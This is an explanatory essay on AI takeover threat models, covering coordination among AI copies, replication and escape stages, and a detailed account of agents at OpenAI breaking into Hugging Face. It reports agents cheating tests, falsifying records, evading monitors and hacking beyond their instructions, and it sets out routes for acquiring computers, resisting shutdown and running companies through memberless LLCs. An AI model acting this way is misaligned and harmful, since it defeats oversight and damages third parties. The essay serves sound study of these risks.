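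The numbers that Karnofsky expected around 2036 could therefore arrive before 2030. But the copies in his scenario all ran on one developer's hardware, while these agents would be spread among many companies and governments. Many would also be much less capable than the systems he had in mind.

Karnofsky's calculation depends most on the size of the training run, since 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations differ by a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI's depends most on the number of tokens in a day's work, which ranges from 240,000 to 8 million. Both calculations also go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Over one recent year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one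 year*. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Speed can partly replace numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. The copies in that forecast are superintelligent, but weaker systems could also be run in smaller numbers at higher speed. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people, with far fewer workers to coordinate.

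### Whether a copy is as useful as a worker

The estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and extra copies don't supply a missing skill. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Ten thousand more evaluations would have helped only if someone could have picked out a good one. Large numbers of copies are a better substitute for ability when one success is enough and is easy to recognise, as in a search for a security flaw.

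Many attempts at a takeover may make up for a low chance of success in each. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on why no individual has ever conquered the world, points out that rivals compete for every opportunity and that societies tend to rein in anyone who becomes too strong. In the discussion below it, a reader imagines a lone human-level AI facing a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping it. Its chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But with 100,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 99 per cent.

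Takeover attempts by many copies of one model would not be independent, because the copies share the same blind spots. An obstacle that stops one copy will probably stop most of the others. Each failure could also alert people and lead them to shut down the remaining copies, so a large population is most dangerous if its members can fail unnoticed.

### How well the work divides

Some work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the greatest speed-up that N equal workers can achieve if a fraction q of the job is sequential:

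speed-up = 1 ÷ (q + (1 − q)/N).

If 5 per cent of a job is sequential, a million workers finish it just under 20 times faster than one worker.

The economist Phil Trammell applies a similar idea to research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. One critic of Karnofsky made the related point that the number of academic papers published each year had risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific progress.

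Identical copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can start with the same knowledge and share their work without years of training, and they will presumably not leave to found a rival company. He still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, but says nobody can tell how much from the number of researchers alone.

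Large numbers would therefore help more with some steps of a takeover than with others. Ten thousand copies could look for flaws in ten thousand computer systems at the same time, but they couldn't test a new weapon until someone had built it.

Even a job that is easy to divide can go wrong when no one is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

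Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

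Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

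A hostile group of agents could have the same problem. All the copies would share responsibility for keeping a plot secret, and one careless copy could expose it. But they could also apply the same remedy by putting one copy in charge of secrecy. The programs that missed more patients also cost less, so the experiments do not show that AI teams are incompetent. The experiments cover only Claude models, in teams whose members all worked towards the same assigned goal.

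*Worse Together* (2026) found that, in its four environments, separate agents for separate users often did worse than a single coordinator. Some agents stopped taking part or left work unfinished, and some requests never reached the agent that needed them. Conflict between agents with incompatible goals can easily escalate into a turf war.

### Shared goals and trust

Karnofsky's conclusion depends on AI systems acting together against people, and much of the criticism focuses on this. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader expected companies to watch their AI systems closely, largely with other AI, which would make a worldwide uprising of AI workers unlikely. Karnofsky replied that researchers did not agree that such oversight would work. He added that the essay was only about what would happen if AI systems did aim to defeat humanity.

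The reader answered that the problem of AI systems trusting each other is connected to the problem of humans overseeing them. Karnofsky had suggested that the systems could simply email each other, and the reader asked what would then stop a human investigator from posing as an AI and asking about the plan. A better way for one AI to verify another's intentions would probably help people verify them too. Companies could also inspect their own systems, while an AI at one company would have no obvious way to inspect an AI at another.

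Someone else asked why systems from different developers would have the same goals. Karnofsky agreed with a third participant that they might not have to, since systems with conflicting goals could form a coalition if each expected to gain, as people sometimes do. He said he would feel "extremely nervous" if safety depended on the systems failing to cooperate.

The objection is weaker for copies of a single model. A reader of *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes how much effort armies put into preventing soldiers from stealing, deserting or overthrowing their commanders. Perfectly loyal copies would need none of this effort. But whether identical copies are loyal to one another depends on their goals. Copies that all aim for the same change in the world are natural allies, while copies that each aim for a high score on their own work gain nothing from one another's success.

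Agents can also come to misbehave together without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, with about 20,000 agents. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told the agent to report a problem that it could not solve as specified.

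Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Seeing the cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on their next problem. The effect on the next problem largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

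Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule.

Cheating therefore spread by example, without secret messages or a common plan. This makes one of Karnofsky's assumptions easier to meet, since a bad habit could spread among many agents before any had a reason to conspire. But copying a shortcut on a coding problem is very different from joining a long and dangerous plot, because the agents did not have to hide anything or trust each other. In most of the experiments, Vaid also supplied the first cheat. Results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test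 in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Whether other AI systems would defend people

The balance-of-power objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no group of hostile systems could defeat all the rest. Karnofsky replies that spreading AI among many owners would not protect people if AI systems collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate. The contest would then be between all AI and all humans, regardless of who owned the hardware.

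This reply assumes that the AI systems would cooperate with each other, which the objectors doubt. If half of 300 million copies remained loyal, the hostile half would face an equal number of loyal copies as well as the people who control the armies and the power stations. The objection is strongest when AI systems come from different developers and have different faults. It is much weaker if most of the world relies on copies of one model, or if the defenders do not notice the attack in time.

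One of Vaid's experiments offers some support for using AIs as defenders. An AI reviewer, running on the same model as the agents that cheated, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer had nothing to gain from approving them, and its rejections did not stop the cheating from spreading. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 34 per cent cheated too, although the cheat was almost always labelled "rejected".

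A real investigation was less encouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, containing roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. They used AI agents to analyse them, as Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*. Some of these analysts adopted the attackers' point of view and described the attackers' actions too charitably. One suggested that a colleague might have overstated its concern, partly because an attacker had received "approval from the board", which was in fact an unauthorised message board where the attacking agents were plotting.

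Albergotti concludes that people cannot yet rely on AI to fight AI. A biased monitor can let an attack through even if it is not on the attackers' side. The investigators did notice the analysts' bias, and the errors do not show that the analysts were secretly helping the attackers. But people would still have to check the monitors' work against the original records, and unlike AI systems, they cannot copy themselves to keep up.

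## How AI agents could obtain computers and resist shutdown

Every copy of an AI system needs chips to run on, and whoever owns the chips can switch it off. To keep running against their owners' wishes, agents would have to get through four stages.

1. Gain access to computers that they have no permission to use, by finding passwords, exploiting flaws in software or persuading someone to let them in.
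2. Run copies of the model there. This takes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, or a connection to a computer that already holds them.
3. Secure computing capacity for the longer term, by paying for it or stealing it.
4. Survive attempts at removal, by hiding, spreading over many machines or getting back in after each clean-up.

How hard each stage is depends on where the agents run. Agents that spread across the internet are beyond their developer's control, but they have to find their own chips and money. Agents that stay hidden inside the company that built them can use its chips and money, and the company keeps their weights loaded, but its security staff can inspect the machines they run on at any time.

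### Replication across the internet

Early research concentrated on agents that leave their developer. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR imagined that a model's weights had left its developer's control through theft, open release or the model's own efforts. Copies of the model make money, for instance by email fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies. They have no legal identity, but they might use shell companies to pass a cloud provider's basic checks. They could also buy gaming chips, which the researchers estimated made up about a tenth of the computing capacity then available for running AI. To avoid the authorities, they could spread across many small, hidden clusters of computers. After talking to specialists, the researchers concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these clusters, and they found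 no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a benchmark based on these steps. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 groups and cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secure system, installing them on new computers and staying there. The Institute tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. A model can meet this standard by succeeding in only 7 per cent of attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting deployments. The Institute judged that they posed no credible threat of replicating. By December 2025,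 it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

RepliBench is now out of date as a measure of how well AI agents can break into computers. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in systems that real companies were defending. The incident is weaker evidence about the other abilities on the Institute's list, because OpenAI was already running the agents, so they did not have to rent a server or install the model anywhere. Some tried to open accounts on another company's website, which blocked them as bots.

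### Why stolen hardware is a poor home for a large model

The best models are big, though companies rarely publish the models' sizes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. Sending that much data out of a company over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team a good chance of noticing. Holding the weights alone would take 13 Nvidia H100s, standard data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 42 good gaming cards with perhaps 24 gigabytes each.

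Agents could split the model among 42 hijacked home computers, but it would then run very slowly. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model in turn. If each hop between computers takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes about two seconds. At that speed, a task needing 100,000 tokens, the low end for work that takes a human programmer an hour, would take more than two days. The computers could work for several agents at once, so their total output need not be tiny, but every agent would be slow. The model would also stall whenever someone switched off one of the machines, unless spare machines held the same part of it. Smaller models fit on a single graphics card but are less capable.

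Most of the world's hijacked devices are therefore of little use for running an advanced model. They can send messages, guess passwords and attack other machines on orders from a model in a data centre, but the data centre's owner can still cut off those orders. Agents trying to operate independently would do better to rent servers that can run such a model, using a false identity, or to break into a company that owns some.

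### METR's assessment of four companies

The other possibility is that agents never leave the AI companies' computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. As in a criminal investigation, METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

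METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, which are the skills the fourth stage requires.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

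To test whether a misbehaving AI could get past Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The result is less alarming because the researcher could plan in private, while the most advanced models had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, and monitors could read that reasoning. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

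METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had some influence over the result. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and could redact non-public details. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish.

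### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. OpenAI gives its own explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which is accompanied by a longer technical report.

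According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the agents' messages in the store, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

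The tests came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

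Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out how to leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for help. Wijk and colleagues found that three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

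#### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Within hours, they had worked out how to find the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

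Some of the work was highly organised. One agent with a large budget became a manager and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. It made some agents recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tests but inform the group. There was also a good deal of confusion, with agents ignoring requests to pause and blocking one another's work.

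The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning it read data from the company's servers, and in the afternoon another agent became able to run commands on them. Agents abandoned other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, and about 700 in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

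Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it unethical. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

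#### How it ended

The attack on Hugging Face had collapsed before OpenAI noticed it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

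OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. When the company later ran it on the records, it found that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround its public products.

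The sudden stop on 12 July is good evidence that agents of this kind still depended on their owner. They had broken into dozens of servers, but their "thinking" happened in test runs that OpenAI paid for, and they stopped when those runs ended. OpenAI had wiped the agents' message board in early July, but new agents built another within days. The company notes that the new agents' model had been in training while the first board was in use. The habit of using a board may therefore have already been part of the model when OpenAI deleted the messages.

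#### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the agents' transcripts and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI itself. They could not question the model that did most of the damage. Their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

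Some of the evidence may be false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents always aimed to deceive the grader and never a human. But people investigating an incident rely on the same records, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts, and Albergotti described how these tend to side with the attackers.

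### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Several computer scientists think the word "rogue" is misleading. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra of Columbia University as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in extremely lax sandboxes, the sealed-off computers used for testing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, called the incident negligence. Alan Woodward, another academic, told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok.

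Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that an agent is a simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and repeats. He says the agent will drift from its original goal if a company runs this loop thousands of times with powerful tools and no supervision. He also distrusts the quotations from the agents' reasoning, because models sometimes produce explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer, and their training data includes many stories about AI going out of control. He proposes stopping such experiments and making companies liable for the damage.

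Newport first described the swarm as a way of dividing one large job. He corrected this on 1 September, after METR's report showed that hundreds of agents had been working on separate tasks. Nobody had assigned these agents to work together. OpenAI believes they learned to do so in training where it did want agents to cooperate.

The critics are right that the agents were not seeking freedom or power, and that ordinary precautions would probably have stopped them. The incident is therefore poor evidence for a plot against humanity, but it is better evidence about the agents' abilities, because the break-ins happened regardless of how reliable the agents' written reasoning is. "What they were trained to do" also differs from what people had told them to do, since the instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. A company can reward persistence in training without intending agents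 to break into someone else's servers when a task proves impossible.

Whether the incident was a rogue deployment in METR's sense is a matter of interpretation, because OpenAI started the runs but did not know that they had become a joint operation.

### From a hidden deployment to control of a company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a more worrying conclusion in her own essay. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She has in mind a takeover by way of the AI company itself.

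1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment on the company's computers.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that should find it.
3. The company goes on supplying chips and building better models. The deployment draws these models in and tries to make them loyal to it.
4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of its successors.
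5. Governments and armies may by then depend on the same systems, which would put hard power within reach.

Readers took her to mean that a takeover might be six months away. She clarified that she expected agents to be capable of the first step by then, around the end of February 2027.

An advantage of this chain is that the AI agents don't need to escape, because the company pays for the electricity at every step. But all five steps have to succeed. If each had an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

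The need for secrecy is one weak point in Cotra's scenario. The July agents crashed a server, set off alarms and left tens of thousands of messages where anyone with access could read them. Cotra replies that they were barely trying to hide from people, and that agents that did try could have covered their tracks better. The alarms also achieved little until 19 July, because the staff who saw the early signs did not understand them. But a deployment of the kind she describes would have to stay hidden for months or years, through changes of hardware and staff, and METR had found agents weak at stealth only a few months before.

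An agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious use for an AI company once the test is over. Step 3 also requires a more durable goal, one that each generation of models can pass to the next, which means solving the alignment problem. There were hints of such a goal in July. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. The theory of power-seeking predicts this behavior, but it lasted only days, and the group's purpose was still to cheat on a benchmark.

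OpenAI has since made the second step harder by requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in text that monitors can understand.

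### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down. He warned that in 6 to 12 months an AI swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that obey a common controller. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. The period he gave is March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

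Amodei said the damage could reach billions of dollars, and more if AI becomes stronger without safeguards. ABC News compares the danger to a security company's faulty update in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. That accidental failure spread because so many organisations relied on the same few suppliers.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, described to the same outlet how agents might escape their developer's control. An agent could arrange with a cloud provider to run on its machines, either as a paying customer or at the expense of someone who had not noticed. OpenAI, or whoever built the agent, could then no longer switch it off. The agent could go on to hack more hardware or look for money.

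Others doubt that anything could capture the whole internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that some experts think a takeover by botnet might not be feasible, and some experts in ABC News' report call the idea far-fetched because the internet is so divided. It consists of many thousands of separate networks with different equipment and software, so a flaw that gives access to one may not work on the next. A swarm that finds new flaws quickly would overcome some of this variety, but defenders can use similar models to find and repair the flaws first.

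The number of machines that AI agents control also matters less than whether the agents can keep running. A botnet of a hundred million cameras and home routers could knock hospitals and banks offline, but it could not run a large model, for the reasons above. The agents controlling it would have to run elsewhere, on suitable chips. If they ran in a few data centres that people could identify, cutting those off would stop them from directing the botnet, although its simpler programs could go on doing harm. Amodei's scenario would come much closer to a lasting loss of control if the agents also held enough rented or stolen servers in enough countries to replace the ones they lost.

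### Removing a rogue AI

A company removes an AI agent from its own computers much as it would respond to any serious break-in. Staff stop the runs, cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. They must also deal with the model, because it may do the same thing again when they restart it. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed training of its most advanced systems. These measures are expensive but straightforward, provided the company knows what has happened and can trust the systems it uses to investigate.

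No single organisation could shut down agents that had spread across the internet. Cloud companies could close their accounts, police could seize servers, and software makers could fix the flaws the agents exploit. These measures work against ordinary botnets, though criminals often rebuild them. Copies of the weights are harder to eliminate, since one forgotten copy on a disk is enough to restart the agents.

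In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined three last resorts that governments might turn to if these measures failed.

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Covering the places where a widely spread AI might be running would take many explosions. They would cripple the services that people live on, might leave protected data centres working, and could look to another nuclear power like the start of a war.
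- **A global internet shutdown.** This would separate the agents from each other and from the machines they control. But engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and no one has authority over all of it. Governments would have to act together, at enormous cost to their own economies, and agents on disconnected servers could simply wait.
- **AI against AI.** Specialised programs could hunt the rogue agents, or spread through networks and compete with them for computing power. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

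None of the three can reliably remove an AI that has already spread around the world, and all would need preparation and international agreement long before an emergency. The first two would also do more harm as society came to rely more on computers, which would make the threat to use them less believable.

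## How software could earn money, run companies and hire people

Agents that have spread across the internet need income to pay for computers and human help. But the law treats a program as property, so a program cannot own money, sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name.

### Earning money without a legal identity

Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern imagined a program that stores backup copies of data for customers. Whoever holds the secret key to some bitcoin can spend it, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. The program could therefore collect fees and pay for its own computing without a bank. It could even run a network of vending machines by hiring someone to fill them, checking the work and paying for it.

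An agent could get its income in several ways.

- Lawful work. An early round of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs worth over $140,000, went badly for AI. Agents failed at 97 per cent of the jobs, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a customer who can rent the same model from its developer has little reason to pay a rogue copy much more than it costs to run.
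- Trading. Software already does much of the trading on financial markets. An agent would need capital and an account, and its rivals would have fast connections and AI of their own.
- Crime. Fraud and extortion need no company or licence, and victims can pay ransoms in cryptocurrency. But each crime gives the police something to investigate.
- A front. A person or an existing company can hold the accounts and sign contracts on the agent's instructions. The collaborator may want a share of the profits, or may believe that the instructions come from a human client.

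A front is the simplest of these arrangements and needs no new law, but whoever legally owns the account can keep the money.

### Bayern's company without members

Bayern's solution was to put the software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business. The owners of an LLC, known as members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the method in four steps.

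1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can still own property, sign contracts, sue and hire lawyers, but nobody inside it has the authority to overrule the program.

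The main legal dispute is whether the company survives the fourth step. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The law lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and Bayern noticed that this rule is not among them, so a founder could apparently override it. A founder would need only one state that allows this, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

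Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not accept an LLC with no members. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses all its members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replied that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York law elsewhere lets an LLC continue for a time without members. Bayern also proposed ways around the problem.

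- The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human one.
- The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers to become members and requires 990 of them to agree to any change. Twenty of them promise in advance to vote no.
- The founder simply names a false member. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to discover the lie and then prove it in court.

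Bayern's case depends on his reading of statutes, which a hostile judge could read differently. His alternative designs strengthen the conclusion, because a court that rejected the memberless company would still have to address the others.

He thought such companies could be useful. A vending business with no owner to enrich might charge lower prices, like a non-profit. He also pointed out that an LLC would not protect a founder who carelessly released a dangerous program, because LLCs do not shield people from liability for their own wrongdoing.

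### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. He doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepted that the pair of LLCs would work. He also argued that software could control ordinary corporations. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a charter that replaced the board of directors with an LLC, and the state registered it. This removed the human directors whom Bayern had thought a corporation must have, although LoPucki did not put any software in charge.

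LoPucki thought software would be safer acting through a company than under a stolen identity. A false identity requires someone to keep appearing in person, and one careful check can expose the fraud. But a company can send a different employee to every meeting without surprising anyone. Software that had extorted bitcoin could use a company to launder it, lease buildings and buy from legitimate suppliers.

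Bayern had argued that all this added little risk, since software could already do the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replied that removing the human makes the company more dangerous, because almost any human controller has limits on what they will do, and the police can threaten to imprison them. Software can also copy itself and form another company within hours, while a human criminal has to recruit a partner who might go to the police.

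He gave the example of ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban on such companies, with a 90 per cent chance of passing it. Software with a company in all ten should expect one to survive. More precisely, if the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one company survives is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Governments could reduce that chance by acting together. LoPucki doubted that they would, because they compete to sell company registrations. In the mid-2000s, registrations provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Most American states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

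LoPucki's argument is strongest while the software remains hidden. In an open conflict, a company is also a target, because it has a registered address, courts can seize its property, and it loses by default if it ignores a lawsuit. Legal rights are of little use to an AI system once governments decide to ignore or abolish them.

### The law in late 2026

Bayern told Cambridge University Press (2021) that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming were close to safe harbours for his methods. Delaware is now considering a form of business designed for AI, called the artificial intelligence company. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, announced the plan in July (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Norm Ai helped draft the bill.

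An AI agent would make the company's decisions, but the company would still have a human or corporate member. The Innovation Attorney explains that this member would keep limited liability only if the company had adequate capital, kept a log of the agent's activity and told everyone it dealt with that it was a supervised test. These conditions would make it hard to use the company to hide. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents about the plan. The plan was still a proposal in November, when Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) described how it would work.

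Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws may not prevent Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A bill in Ohio addresses that method more directly. Its original text would bar AI from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. But Ohio would still have to decide what to do about companies formed in more permissive states.

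Easy copying also undermines liability. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that an owner could split a business among many AI companies with almost no money in each. A rule requiring each company to hold some capital would then achieve little. If all the companies ran on one model, a single flaw could make them all cause harm at once.

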